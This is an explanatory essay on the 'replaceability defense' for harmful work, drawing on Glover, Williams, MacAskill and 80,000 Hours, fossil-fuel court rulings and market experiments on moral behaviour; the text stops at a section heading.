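# What people owe when they justify harmful work by saying someone worse would do it

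## What is the replaceability defense?

The replaceability defense is the claim that taking part in harmful work is justified because otherwise someone else would do it and cause at least as much harm. People usually express it as "if I don't do it, somebody else will". Philosophers discuss it mostly through examples from weapons research and the arms trade, but it could be used to defend almost any job that nobody should do. The replacement is the person or organization that would step in, and the counterfactual is what would have happened if the actor had chosen otherwise.

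Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, used the defense on 25 July 2002. He said Britain could stop its defence industry operating if it wished, but the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". *If I don't do it somebody else will*, a short essay on the philosophy website Butterflies and Wheels, quotes the remark and credits it to The Mirror.

Arms exports were already controversial that month. On 8 July the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, had disclosed that Britain was licensing parts for F-16 fighters that the United States would sell to Israel, as Mepham and Eavis recount in *The Missing Link in Labour's Foreign Policy* (2002). On 23 July, according to Hansard (2002), the official record of Parliament, the MP Menzies Campbell asked Straw to suppose that the F-16 pilot whose missile had just caused many casualties in Gaza had been using a British-made cockpit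 display. Straw said that day that the government's licensing criteria balance considerations that often conflict. Blair's remark, which concerned the defence industry as a whole, makes such balancing look pointless, because there seems to be no reason to weigh the harm of a sale if that harm will happen anyway.

Blair left his listeners to draw the conclusion. To reach it they need something like this:

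1. Britain could refuse to supply the arms.
2. If Britain refused, another country would supply them.
3. The other country's sales would do at least as much harm as Britain's.
4. Refusing would cost Britain something, such as jobs.
5. Supplying the arms is wrong only if refusing would lead to less harm.

So Britain may go on selling.

The argument depends on the seller losing something by refusing. If Britain gained nothing by selling arms, the fact that its sales did no extra harm would give it no reason to sell. Mepham and Eavis thought the loss would be small. They cite a 2001 study by two Ministry of Defence economists and two academics, who estimated that halving defence exports would eliminate nearly 49,000 defence jobs and create around 67,000 jobs elsewhere over five years, at lower average pay.

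Only the last premise is a moral one. It belongs to consequentialist ethics, the family of theories on which the rightness of an act depends entirely on its consequences. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, says that an action isn't wrong if it would make no difference. A consequentialist compares what happens if a person acts with what happens if the person refuses, and where the two are equally bad, the badness gives no reason to refuse. Butterflies and Wheels misreads consequentialism when it claims that even a consequentialist must call an act wrong if it has a bad consequence.

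Non-consequentialist theories let other things count too, such as rights, promises, flat prohibitions, or who does the deed. Butterflies and Wheels is more convincing here. It imagines some young men who come across an old man alone. One of them has decided that they should rob him, and nobody can talk him out of it. If another of them does the robbing instead, he is not blameless just because the old man would have lost his money anyway.

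One objection is that the defense permits too much. In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), the Polish translation of a paper first published in English in 1975, the British philosopher Jonathan Glover points out that somebody will always take the job of hired killer, gas-chamber supervisor at Belsen or chief torturer for the South African police. Few people would take the argument seriously in those cases. Yet Glover also thought it very hard to rebut, especially for anyone who judges actions mainly by their consequences. Mepham and Eavis make the same objection to the British government, which does not accept "others will sell it" as a reason to sell drugs or child pornography. They add that the human rights agreements Britain has signed bind it whatever other sellers do.

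### Two versions of the defense

Blair's remark is an example of the no-difference version, in which the replacement would do the same harm. In the lesser-evil version, the replacement would do more harm.

They support different conclusions. If the replacement would do exactly the same harm, the harm drops out of the comparison and something else has to decide the matter, usually what the actor stands to gain. If the replacement would do more, the comparison itself gives a reason to take the job, and a strict consequentialist may conclude that the actor ought to take it. (The philosopher William MacAskill has used replaceability to defend taking well-paid, morally controversial jobs in order to give the money away.)

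The lesser-evil version also needs more evidence. Anyone who uses it has to know how bad the replacement would be and, less obviously, how he will behave in the job. Glover imagines a scientist who takes a post in chemical weapons research, partly because he needs the money and partly because he means to work as slowly as he can without being fired. His defense holds only while he works slowly. Glover doubts that such a man could keep this up without damage, since people find it hard to stop constant lying in one part of life from affecting the rest.

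The lesser-evil version of the replaceability defense compares possible sellers, unlike a similarly named argument used by arms exporters, which compares possible buyers. Mepham and Eavis discuss this second argument, which claims that arming a brutal regime can be the lesser of two evils because the alternative regime is worse. Britain armed Iraq in the 1980s on this reasoning because it feared Iran.

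### Small shares and spirals

People often confuse the defense with the claim that one person's share is too small to matter. Glover distinguished the two. Someone who gives nothing to famine relief may say that the problem is so vast that a donation would make almost no difference. The weapons scientist makes a stronger claim, that refusing would make no difference at all because another chemist would do the work. A voter in a lopsided election can also say that staying home would change nothing, but for a different reason. Nobody would vote in his place, but his vote would not affect the result.

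Glover thought the small-share argument was usually a bad one. Saving one life matters even if millions of people are still hungry. Small harms also add up, as he illustrated with a story. A hundred armed bandits descend on a village where a hundred unarmed villagers are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate. A week later they plan to do it again, but some of them now have scruples. One bandit suggests that each of them take one bean from every plate instead, since each plate holds a hundred beans and nobody can perceive the difference one bean makes. They do this, and the villagers go just as hungry as before, but every bandit leaves satisfied that he has done no villager any perceptible harm.

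Glover answers with what he calls the principle of divisibility. Where harm is a matter of degree, an act whose effect is too small to notice still counts as its fraction of the total. If a hundred people each do such an act and together cause noticeable harm, each has done a hundredth of it. So each bandit has taken 100 of the village's 10,000 beans, which is one lunch.

The principle fits harms that build up gradually. Glover's other example is an electric heater left on during a power shortage, which might lengthen everybody's blackout by a hundredth of a second. The principle does not fit an election, where a sharp line separates winning from losing. If one candidate has 1,000 votes, a rival needs 1,001 to win, and a vote that doesn't bring anyone up to the line doesn't change the result.

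None of this answers the replaceability defense. If one of the bandits stays at home, each villager keeps a bean. But if a reserve bandit is waiting outside the village, ready to fill any gap, the villagers lose all 10,000 beans whether or not a particular bandit joins the raid. He can then say truthfully that his absence would have saved them nothing. Dividing the harm among the bandits shows how large his share is, but it doesn't give him a reason to stay at home if someone else will take that share.

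Glover rejected the popular objection "What if everyone reasoned like this?" Drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, he argued that anyone who asks this has to describe the act properly. The scientist's act is something like "taking a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take". The more of these details the description includes, the closer the answer comes to what would happen if one person acted alone. Leaving the details out can be dangerous, because a state that asked only what would happen if every state disarmed might disarm alone and be destroyed.

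He gave more weight to side effects. A chemist who turns down the weapons job can look for more useful research, which the replacement might never have thought of. Refusing on principle may also lower the standing of weapons work among his colleagues, if only slightly, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite.

Some side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. When fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls, and then even fewer buy it. A small party that loses votes looks less worth voting for next time, so a seemingly pointless vote for a certain loser may help to slow a decline or start a recovery. A scientist's refusal could perhaps work the same way, by making the next refusal a little easier. Glover conceded that people can rarely tell where a spiral begins or how fast it will run. He also conceded that side effects will sometimes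 favour taking the job. An obscure scientist with a large family, little money and almost no other prospects may influence nobody by refusing.

### George and Jim

The British philosopher Bernard Williams had already described a very similar man. His essay "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973) contains the two cases philosophers still use most often to test the defense.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His poor health limits the jobs he can take. His wife has to work to support the family, which strains everyone because they have small children. An older chemist says he can get George a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George replies that he cannot accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist is not keen on them either, but he points out that the job and the laboratory will still exist if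 George refuses. He knows that the job would then go to a young chemist who has no scruples about it and would probably pursue the research with more zeal. He approached George partly because that zeal alarms him. George's wife sees nothing especially wrong with the research.

The older chemist uses both versions of the defense when he argues that the work will go on without George and that it will go faster.

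Jim is on a botanical expedition in South America when he comes to a small town square where twenty Indians are tied up against a wall, facing armed men in uniform. The captain explains that the captives are local people picked at random, and that his men are about to shoot them as a warning after recent protests against the government. Because Jim is an honoured visitor, the captain offers him the privilege of shooting one captive himself. If Jim accepts, the others will go free. If he declines, a soldier named Pedro will kill all twenty, as he was about to do when Jim arrived. Jim considers seizing a gun and holding off the soldiers, but sees that it would not work. The captives and the other villagers understand the offer and are begging him to accept.

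Under utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that aims at the greatest total well-being, both men should go ahead. Williams thought this was wrong for George and probably right for Jim, though not obviously right. He thought a utilitarian who finds Jim's answer obvious overlooks that each person is specially responsible for what he himself does, as opposed to what other people do. George's opposition to these weapons is also one of the commitments he has built his life around. Williams argued that asking him to drop it whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce more well-being is an attack on his integrity in a literal sense, because it cuts him off from the convictions his actions come from.

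Glover was not persuaded by the opposing idea, which he named after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who had said in his Nobel lecture that a brave man may have to let the lie come into the world but need not let it come through him. Glover objected that people can overrule a moral feeling without losing their integrity. A man may feel revulsion at experiments on animals, think about what the experiments contribute to medicine, and decide that his first reaction went too far. It is also hard to tell moral feelings from other feelings. An atheist who went to church as a child may feel guilty for lying in bed on a Sunday, and is right to ignore the guilt.

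Glover also judged people separately from their acts. If Jim said he couldn't bring himself to shoot, Glover would think he was too strongly influenced by an admirable trait. But Glover would think Jim was too fond of his own virtue if he cited an article by Bernard Williams and said he must preserve his integrity at the cost of nineteen lives.

That joke is a much stronger objection to Jim's refusing than to George's. If Jim shoots, nineteen people standing in front of him will certainly live. George can expect only to slow a weapons programme somewhat by taking the job, and he has only the word of a colleague who wants him to take it. Someone can consistently accept the lesser-evil version for Jim and reject it for George while still taking consequences into account.

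### Justification, complicity and duties

A justification shows that an act was right, or at least permissible, in the circumstances. An excuse concedes that the act was wrong but gives a reason to blame the person less. Butterflies and Wheels illustrates the difference with people whom a regime forces to commit atrocities or be killed. The threat makes us judge them less harshly, but it doesn't make the atrocities right. People who use the replaceability defense want to justify their work. If that justification failed, George's poverty might still excuse him.

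Complicity is responsibility for knowingly contributing to a wrong that someone else mainly commits. Britain contributes when it sells parts for a missile that others fire, and George contributes even though others will release the gas. Having a willing replacement does not change the fact that they, not the replacement, made the contribution. Philosophers disagree about how much blame this carries.

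Jim's position is closer to dirty hands, where someone does the right thing overall but still commits a wrong in doing it. If he shoots, nineteen people go home, but he has killed a man who had done nothing to him. Many people think he owes something for that, even if he chose correctly. A strict consequentialist finds the idea puzzling, since on that view doing the best available act involves no wrong.

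Negative duties are duties not to do things, such as killing or arming killers, while positive duties are duties to do things, such as rescuing or warning people. Many people think negative duties are stricter, so it would be worse for Jim to shoot a captive than to stand aside knowing that Pedro will shoot the same man. Glover doubted that the distinction makes such a large moral difference.

The replaceability defense answers the claim that someone has a duty not to do something. Blair was replying to people who thought Britain should stop selling arms, and he said that stopping would achieve nothing. Even if he was right, perhaps Britain should have done something else, such as pressing the other sellers to stop too. Mepham and Eavis thought the proper response to less scrupulous competitors was to work for high common standards. The question of what else a person owes is more pressing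 for George than for Jim, because Jim fires once while George goes back to the laboratory every morning. Over time, George's keen rival may find other work, and George may become zealous himself. Even if the older chemist was right that George could accept the job without doing wrong, we still need to ask what obligations came with it.

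## When does the defense succeed?

Anyone who uses the replaceability defense is predicting what would happen if they refused. A simple formula shows how accurate the prediction has to be:

added harm = harm the actor does − (probability that someone else fills the place × harm the replacement does)

The formula assumes that an unfilled job does no harm. Suppose a chemist would do 90 units of harm in a weapons job and his replacement would do 100. If there is a 95% chance that someone else takes the job, refusing leads to 95 units of harm on average, so the chemist prevents 5 units by accepting. If the chance is 80%, refusing leads to only 80 units on average, so he adds 10 by accepting. At 90%, accepting and refusing lead to the same average harm.

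The break-even probability is the actor's harm divided by the replacement's. In the no-difference version the two harms are equal, so the actor breaks even only if the replacement is certain to appear, and any doubt means that he adds expected harm. The lesser-evil version requires less certainty because the actor would do less harm than the replacement. If he would do half as much, for example, he breaks even at 50%.

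Skill weakens the defense, because employers try to hire the best candidate, and in harmful work the best candidate may well do the most harm. If a chemist would do 110 units of harm and his replacement would do 100, he adds 10 by taking the job, even if the replacement is certain. To do less harm than the runner-up, he has to be worse at the job or hold back on purpose, as Glover's slow-working scientist planned to.

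### Would someone else take the job?

Much of the writing on this question comes from 80,000 Hours, a British organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good. Its founders, William MacAskill and Benjamin Todd, belong to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how they can help others the most.

An early post, 80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect* (2012), applied the defense to investment banking. Top banks have plenty of applicants, so a graduate who turns down a job mostly changes who gets it. If she takes it and gives away half her pay, charities receive money that the next applicant would have kept. According to the post, her taking the job still does some harm, but less than it first appears.

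Todd later thought that his organisation, 80,000 Hours, had made too much of the idea. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), he pointed out that an employer that loses its first choice for a skilled job often can't find anyone suitable at the same salary. Replaceability shows that a person's true effect is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller. If it is half as large, someone who appears to do a lot of harm still does half that much.

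In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, the blogger Ben Kuhn gives one reason why places go unfilled. Some firms have no fixed number of jobs and hire everyone who is good enough. He calls this threshold hiring, and his example is the trading firm Jane Street (which he doesn't consider unethical). If someone who joined such a firm had stayed away, it would have had one fewer employee. The probability in the formula is therefore zero, and she is responsible for all the harm she does.

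Most employers do limit how many people they hire, but even then an extra applicant can create part of a job, as 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) explains. If one more jobseeker lowers the going wage from $15.01 to $15.00, and the lower wage has an even chance of leading to one more hire, she has created half a job on average. Real firms don't react to a one-cent change, but a thousand new applicants would change wages and hiring, and each would account on average for a thousandth of the change.

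How much of a job she creates depends on how strongly employers and workers respond to wages, which economists measure as the elasticities of demand and supply:

extra jobs = elasticity of demand ÷ (elasticity of supply + elasticity of demand)

The result is close to one if employers hire many more people when wages dip, and close to zero if other workers leave for different industries as soon as wages dip. One minus this result is the probability used in the first formula. The estimates of extra jobs below come from 80,000 Hours. The last column applies them to an actor who would do 90 units of harm and a replacement who would do 100.

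| Kind of work | Extra jobs per entrant | Chance that someone else fills the place | Effect of taking the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades with a fixed number of licences or training places | about 0 | about 1 | prevents about 10 units |
| Work with easily transferable skills, such as banking | under 0.5 | over 0.5 | between preventing 10 and adding 40 |
| Work that people strongly want to do, such as charity jobs | perhaps 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | adds 40 to 90 |
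| Highly specialised work | close to 1 | close to 0 | adds almost 90 |

These are educated guesses. 80,000 Hours found hardly any research measuring the elasticities for particular industries, and it covers groups such as Norwegian teachers and hospital nurses. In a comment under Kuhn's essay, Todd put the usual number of extra jobs between 0.2 and 0.8. Even his lowest figure implies only an 80% chance of replacement, which is below the 90% the chemist needs.

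Paul Christiano, another effective altruist who had written about replaceability, thought Kuhn went too far on threshold hiring. When a whole industry becomes crowded, firms gradually raise their hiring standards, and people who would have got in a few years earlier no longer do. A new employee may therefore displace someone later and at a different firm. Christiano still agreed that joining the industry makes it bigger to some extent.

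If the actor takes the job, the candidate he displaces takes a second job, displacing someone who takes a third, and so on. In his master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) calls this the iteration effect. A simple analysis leaves out this chain and compares the actor with only one replacement. If the actor refuses and works elsewhere, he starts a chain there too.

The harm a displaced rival does elsewhere can easily outweigh a small benefit. At a 95% chance of replacement, the chemist who does 90 units of harm prevents 5 on average. But suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the rival he displaced will do 100 units of harm in another laboratory, in a post that would otherwise have stayed empty. That adds 10 units on average, so by taking the job the chemist increases the expected harm by 5.

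Kuhn concluded that people usually can't work out what would happen if they refused. Christiano answered that in such cases they should fall back on supply and demand instead of assuming that nobody would replace them. Todd advised asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you. The question is sensible, though a recruiter has reasons to give a discouraging or flattering answer. George, in Williams's example, had unusually good evidence because the older chemist knew who was next in line.

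### Coal and oil left in the ground

Courts have had to answer the same question about fossil fuels. Companies that want to open a mine or an oil well often say that if the authorities refuse, the same fuel will come from somewhere else. Lawyers and economists call this market substitution.

The New South Wales Land and Environment Court (2019) in Australia considered the defense in *Gloucester Resources*, a case about the proposed Rocky Hill mine, which would have produced coking coal for steelmaking. The company used both versions of the defense. Its expert, Dr Fisher, said that without new Australian mines, investors would open mines in countries such as India and Indonesia, so emissions would be at least as high. He added that emissions might even rise, because Australian mines meet some of the world's strictest environmental standards.

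The court rejected both for lack of evidence. Nobody had shown how the price of Rocky Hill's coal compared with the price of its likely substitutes, so the court could not tell whether other coal would replace it. India had introduced a coal tax and tighter pollution rules. Poorer countries might also follow if Australia took the lead by refusing new mines. This point resembles Glover's idea of a spiral, in which one refusal makes the next a little easier.

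The court's reasoning about other Australian mines is less convincing. Experts agreed that mines already open or approved in Australia could supply the steelmakers. This is a good answer to the claim that production would move to dirtier mines abroad, but it supports the claim that refusing Rocky Hill would make no difference, because the other Australian mines would supply the coal instead. The court nevertheless found that refusal would prevent a meaningful amount of emissions. That can be right only if the other mines would not have replaced all of Rocky Hill's output.

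A US federal appeals court had dealt with this more directly in *WildEarth Guardians* (2017), which the Australian court discussed at length. The Bureau of Land Management had approved coal leases on the assumption that if it refused them, buyers would get exactly the same amount of coal elsewhere. The appeals court called this assumption irrational, because making coal scarcer should raise its price and lead people to burn less of it. The bureau had not even compared the price of coal from the leases with the price of other coal.

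In *R (on the application of Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024), a case about an oil project at Horse Hill in Surrey, the UK Supreme Court cited a United Nations report based on studies of supply and demand. According to the report, the world consumes 0.2 to 0.6 barrels less for every barrel that one region leaves undeveloped, so other producers replace between 40% and 80% of the missing oil. On these figures, if a producer's oil did 90 units of harm and the same amount of its rivals' oil did 100, pumping it would still add between 10 and 50 units.

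The majority also rejected the idea that the operators had no control over emissions from burning their oil. According to Cornerstone Barristers' *Finch vs Surrey County Council judgment handed down*, the judges thought the operators had complete control over those emissions because they could choose not to extract the oil.

Later in 2024 the developer of a coal mine at Whitehaven in north-west England argued that its coal would be cheaper for British and European buyers, so American coal would stay in the ground. King & Spalding's *Following Finch planning permission for coal mine quashed* reports that Mr Justice Holgate disagreed. He reasoned that American companies would sell their coal to someone else, such as China, and the world would end up with more coal, more steel and more emissions.

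The argument has worked better for Shell. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered the company to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030, in a case brought by the environmental group Milieudefensie. An appeals court overturned the order three years later. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the appeal judges agreed that Shell had a duty to cut its emissions but couldn't settle on a percentage. Loyens & Loeff's *Background of the Shell litigation* describes substitution as central to their reasoning. If Shell cut its emissions, including those from its customers, other companies might sell the fuel instead, and global emissions might not fall by the same amount.

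The Dutch Supreme Court heard the case in May 2026. Shell argued that a binding target would be ineffective and counter-productive, according to AFP's *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026). In *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal* (2026), Milieudefensie says it expects a ruling in the first half of 2027.

Shell's success doesn't necessarily contradict the other rulings. If a company stops selling petrol, a rival can sell that petrol instead and may need only a few extra tankers to do it. Replacing oil that a company stops pumping may cost more, because rivals have to find and pump other oil. The substitution argument should therefore be weaker in the second case Milieudefensie filed, in April 2026, in which it demands that Shell stop drilling for oil and gas in new fields.

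### MacAskill's case for controversial careers

MacAskill (2013) makes the most careful philosophical use of the defense in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. He argued that someone who wants to help others can often do more good by taking a lucrative but morally controversial job and giving away much of the pay than by giving from a harmless job that pays less. By controversial jobs he meant work in petrochemicals, the arms industry and parts of finance. He excluded "reprehensible" careers such as hit man, drug dealer or concentration camp guard.

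The obvious objection is that nobody may harm some people to help others. For example, a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with her organs. MacAskill agreed about the surgeon but tried to show that many controversial jobs are different.

MacAskill imagines Sophie, who could work as an engineer for a petrochemical company and give much of her salary to charity. Carbon dioxide spreads through the atmosphere, so it harms the same people whoever emits it. If Sophie refuses the job, someone else will take it and cause at least as much pollution. She may even pollute less, because she cares about the problem. So nobody is worse off if she accepts, and the people who receive her donations are better off. MacAskill says that if the world's poorest people knew all this, they would all ask her to take the job.

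Under his first condition, a harmful job can be acceptable if it leaves none of its supposed victims worse off than they would otherwise have been. He compares Sophie with Jim, whose victim was about to die anyway.

The condition is very sensitive to the premise that someone else would take Sophie's job. If there is even a small chance that nobody would, taking it may expose people to pollution they would otherwise have avoided, and many of them will never receive any of her donations. Her gifts may still do far more good than the pollution does harm, but some people would then be losing so that others can gain, which is what made the surgeon's case troubling.

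MacAskill's second case is a trader who speculates on wheat. Her trades make food prices less stable, which hurts poor people. If she refuses the job, another trader will take it, but he will trade different goods at different times and hurt different people. So even if she does less harm in total, some of the people she hurts are worse off than if she had refused.

Here MacAskill relies on a second condition, that the harm is a foreseen but unintended side effect. The trader wants money to give away and would happily earn it another way. If she does less harm than her replacement would, he compares her to someone who diverts a runaway train from five people towards one. She would then have a reason to take the job even if she gave nothing away. If she does at least as much harm as her replacement would, he compares her to a pilot who bombs an arms factory to shorten a war, knowing that some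 civilians nearby will die. Her donations then have to do much more good than her trading does harm.

Intentions are a weaker excuse than MacAskill suggests, because plenty of ordinary traders don't intend to make anyone hungry either. The philanthropist differs from them in how much she donates, so much of the argument depends on how much good the money does.

MacAskill then turns to integrity, Williams's main concern. He accepts that George has a strong reason to refuse the weapons job, but gives two conditions under which others don't. The first is that the person has no deep commitment against the work. Many people have no particular objection to finance or oil, and many young people haven't formed deep commitments at all. The second is that the person's commitment rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner may hate the thought of working for an oil company because people who do so usually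 make climate change worse. If she could do more to slow climate change by working there and donating her salary, MacAskill thinks integrity requires her to rethink her objection.

That works if the campaigner objects only to the effects. But she may also object to taking part, whatever the effects, and in that case she hasn't made a mistake. MacAskill's best supporting example is Friedrich Engels, who hated his job at a capitalist firm but kept it to support Karl Marx. Engels doesn't seem to have betrayed his principles. But he was serving a cause he had chosen, whereas the older chemist wanted George to make the weapons programme a little less bad.

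MacAskill's test case for harm is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis. Schindler used the money to save 1,200 Jews, and he deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. Almost everyone admires him. MacAskill argues that any objection to controversial careers has to account for why Schindler acted well, and he doubts many objections can.

Schindler's case shows that working for an evil organisation is not always wrong, but it gives Sophie less support. The people he saved were his own workers, who were in immediate danger from the regime he supplied, and he had few other ways to protect them. A graduate choosing between oil and medicine is in a very different position.

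### The later advice from 80,000 Hours

MacAskill later co-wrote an 80,000 Hours article, *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, that reaches a very different conclusion. It advises that in the vast majority of cases it is a mistake to take a job whose direct effects are seriously harmful, even if the benefits seem greater, and it gives five reasons.

1. The work may violate people's rights.
2. It probably has hidden costs. It can damage a person's reputation, character, motivation and career prospects, and it makes such jobs look more acceptable to others, who probably won't give their pay away.
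3. The person has probably overestimated the benefits. Estimates that look unusually good tend to be too optimistic, people deceive themselves, and the record of those who did harm for the greater good is terrible.
4. Moral theories that count only consequences may be wrong. In a survey of 931 philosophers, fewer than a quarter accepted or leaned towards consequentialism. Doing things that others consider wrong also makes them less willing to cooperate.
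5. There is often a similar job nearby that does no serious harm.

The paper allows for exceptions. It suggests, as a rough impression, that many philosophers would let someone cause harm or violate rights if the benefits were about 100 times as large. People closer to consequentialism might accept 10 times, and people further from it might want more than 1,000. A much smaller ratio may be enough if those harmed consent or if the harm is only a side effect, perhaps two to five times in the case of a side effect. These figures all assume that the person knows the size of the harms and benefits. Because nobody really does, the paper recommends extra caution.

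They try the rule on someone who earns $200,000 a year in finance and gives $50,000 to a charity that distributes malaria nets. They estimate that each dollar does as much good as $80 given to a random American, so the donation is worth $4 million. One rough estimate puts the harm from a finance job at about $70,000 a year, and another puts the damage from jobs that raise the risk of a financial crisis at $42,000. They put the benefits at more than 50 times the harm but don't think that settles the matter, so they also ask whether the job uses people as a means, whether those who lose out have consented, and whether it is exploitative or unjust. Selling mortgages to people who can't afford them, while hiding the risks, fails these tests, but trading against wealthy investors who know the risks probably passes.

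The rule sets a much higher bar for the lesser-evil version than the formula at the start of this section does. The chemist who does 90 units of harm and has a 95% chance of being replaced prevents 95 units by taking the job, barely more than he causes. To reach 100 to 1, he would have to do 9,000 units of good, and even the most lenient ratio, 10 to 1, would require 900. Jim's ratio is only 19 to 1, even though the captives are begging him to accept.

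Requiring someone to do 100 times as much good as harm can't be the right test for everyone who takes a job to keep out someone worse. It fits a person who harms one group to help another. But if the same people would suffer whoever held the job, and would suffer less under the person who took it, the requirement seems strange.

### What changed, and what a true premise would leave

In 2013 MacAskill asked which career does the most good, while the later article, which he co-wrote, is about the slightly different question of whether a harmful job is permissible. But his advice changed too. He had said that controversial careers are often better, and in the later article he says that seriously harmful ones are almost always a mistake. The article's list of jobs that probably do too much harm, even for someone who donates, includes weapons development, with oil and gas as possible additions.

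In the later text, 80,000 Hours relies much less on replaceability. In Sophie's case, replaceability meant that no harm counted against the job, so almost any donation was enough to justify it. In the finance example, 80,000 Hours counts most of the harm and mentions replaceability only as one reason why the estimate may be too high. Todd had already moved in this direction in 2015, when he admitted that 80,000 Hours had sometimes suggested in its early days that a person's direct effect was close to zero, and had used this as a partial defence of harmful jobs. He apologised for having been slow to correct it. Earlier, in a comment under Kuhn's essay, he had denied that 80,000 Hours ever made such a claim.

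The authors also came to take some old objections more seriously. MacAskill had thought that a high earner at risk of burning out or picking up her colleagues' values could protect herself by joining a group of like-minded people or publicly promising to give. The later article treats the same dangers as reasons to avoid the job. The 2012 banking post had dismissed the idea that one person's career choice could influence others, but the later article counts that influence among the hidden harms. It still uses Schindler as an example, but treats his case as an emergency and an exception.

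Suppose a replacement who is at least as bad will certainly take the job if the actor declines it. The objections about wages, unfilled posts and market substitution no longer apply. The warning about overconfidence is much weaker, although the actor may still be wrong about how much good his donations do. The objections about harm to his character and reputation, and about the encouragement he gives to others, still apply. He may also have a better job available, since keeping out a slightly worse person is seldom the most useful thing anyone can do.

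The Australian court thought that the substitution argument would not have justified approving Rocky Hill even if its premise had been true. It found a "logical flaw" in the argument, because a mine's unacceptable effects don't become acceptable just because another mine might cause the same ones. The court weakens this point by repeatedly calling the other mine hypothetical and uncertain. Still, if the harm is unacceptable wherever it comes from, as the court claims, it would be unacceptable even if another mine were certain to cause it. This won't persuade a strict consequentialist, who wants to know what refusing would achieve. The court's answer makes more sense for a public authority, which has to decide whether the proposed mine is acceptable and may later have to decide about the next one.

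The objection from rights is harder to answer. Todd gave the example of someone whom a hitman is about to shoot. Most theories that reject consequentialism say it would still be wrong for you to shoot the victim a moment earlier, even though his death is certain and the defense's factual premise is therefore true.

MacAskill's first condition does not clearly rule out a hit man who takes a contract that another killer would otherwise have carried out, and who donates the fee. The target would have died anyway, so he is no worse off, and the people who receive the money are better off. MacAskill does exclude hit men, partly because a morally sensitive person could hardly do such work and because it would give philanthropy a bad name. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's critical blog post *If you want to do the most good* finds these reasons too weak, because many people who do terrible things consider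 themselves good, and in parts of Latin America drug lords who build schools and houses are widely admired.

In a comment on the post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggested a clearer limit. Replaceability can matter for jobs that cause harm indirectly, but it can't justify work that is wrong in itself, such as grossly violating someone's rights. The post's author replied with an example of ten hit men who each give the victim a dose of poison too small to kill him, though together the doses do. No single dose obviously violates his right to life. To deny these men the defense, Chappell's limit has to cover people who knowingly contribute to a violation, and it might then also deny the defense to some of the weapons makers and food speculators whom MacAskill wanted to defend.

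When the replacement is certain, the defense is most convincing if the people who bear the harm also benefit from the actor's taking the job. Schindler's workers had good reason to want him, and not someone else, in charge of the factory, but the charitable hit man's target gains nothing from being shot by him rather than by another killer.

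## Does having the excuse make people behave worse?

Economists have run experiments to see whether people do more harm when they can tell themselves that someone else would do it anyway. The best-known series began in Bonn in 2012 with the experiment in Falk and Szech's *Morals and Markets* (2013), which offered people money to let a healthy young mouse with a life expectancy of about two years be killed. Participants first watched a video of mice dying in a gas-filled cage, and their choices determined whether a real mouse died. As Econlib's *Of Mice and Men* (2013) points out, the mice were already due to be killed, so only the participants could save them.

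### Mice and markets

Falk and Szech had some participants decide alone whether to take €10 and let a mouse die, and 57 of 124 (46%) took the money. Others bargained in pairs over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Over ten rounds, 26 of 36 sellers (72%) were willing to accept €10 or less. In a third version, with seven buyers and nine sellers, people were also much more willing to let a mouse die than those who decided alone, and the price of a mouse's life fell sharply. Falk and Szech concluded that markets tend to lower moral values.

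Only the larger market gave anyone the replacement excuse. It had seven buyers and nine sellers, so if each buyer took one mouse, two sellers were left over, and a seller who refused might just make room for one of them. In the pairs, either trader could save the mouse by refusing to deal, so the jump from 46% to 72% must have had some other cause.

Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, also doubted that markets were the cause. They argued that the people deciding alone were the ones in a normal market, because shoppers usually take or leave a fixed price, as when they choose between ordinary and fair-trade chocolate. The two versions differed in several other ways. For example, the pairs played ten rounds but received money for only one, so each deal had a one-in-ten chance of counting. Almost the same share of mice died in both versions, 45.9% when people decided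 alone and 47.7% in the pairs.

Falk and Szech answered the last point by arguing that it takes two people to kill a mouse in the pairs, so if everyone had kept to their private standards, only 45.9% × 45.9%, or 21.1%, of the mice should have died. Breyer and Weimann replied that this figure is too low, because someone who would settle for €5 can make a deal with someone who wants €15. They are right, but their own comparison still doesn't work. Every deal needs at least one trader who will accept €10 or less, and if 45.9% of people will do so, up to 70.7% of pairs could have reached a deal. The actual figure lies between these limits, so we can't tell from it whether standards fell.

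Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of the market from the effect of playing many rounds. In Zurich, 604 people took part in a version with up to 20 Swiss francs at stake. If they took the money, the experimenters did not donate the 60 francs that would have paid for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. The table shows the share of participants who would give up the operation for 10 francs or less.

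| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Two people bargain | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Bargaining made no significant difference when the number of rounds was the same, but playing ten rounds instead of one significantly raised the share. Part of this rise comes from the counting method, because the ten-round figures use the lowest price each person accepted in any round, as Falk and Szech had done. When calculated from each person's median price, the share was about 57% in both ten-round versions, still clearly higher than in a single round.

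Among those who decided alone for ten rounds, 41 of 98 never changed their price, and they behaved just like the people who decided once. Of the other 57, 51 would give up the operation for 10 francs or less in their least generous round, but only 24 would in their most generous round. Bartling and colleagues tentatively suggest that behaving well in one round made people feel entitled to behave badly in another. If so, this is a problem for anyone who takes a harmful job intending to hold back, like Glover's slow-working scientist, because he has to make the same choice every day.

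### Groups of eight

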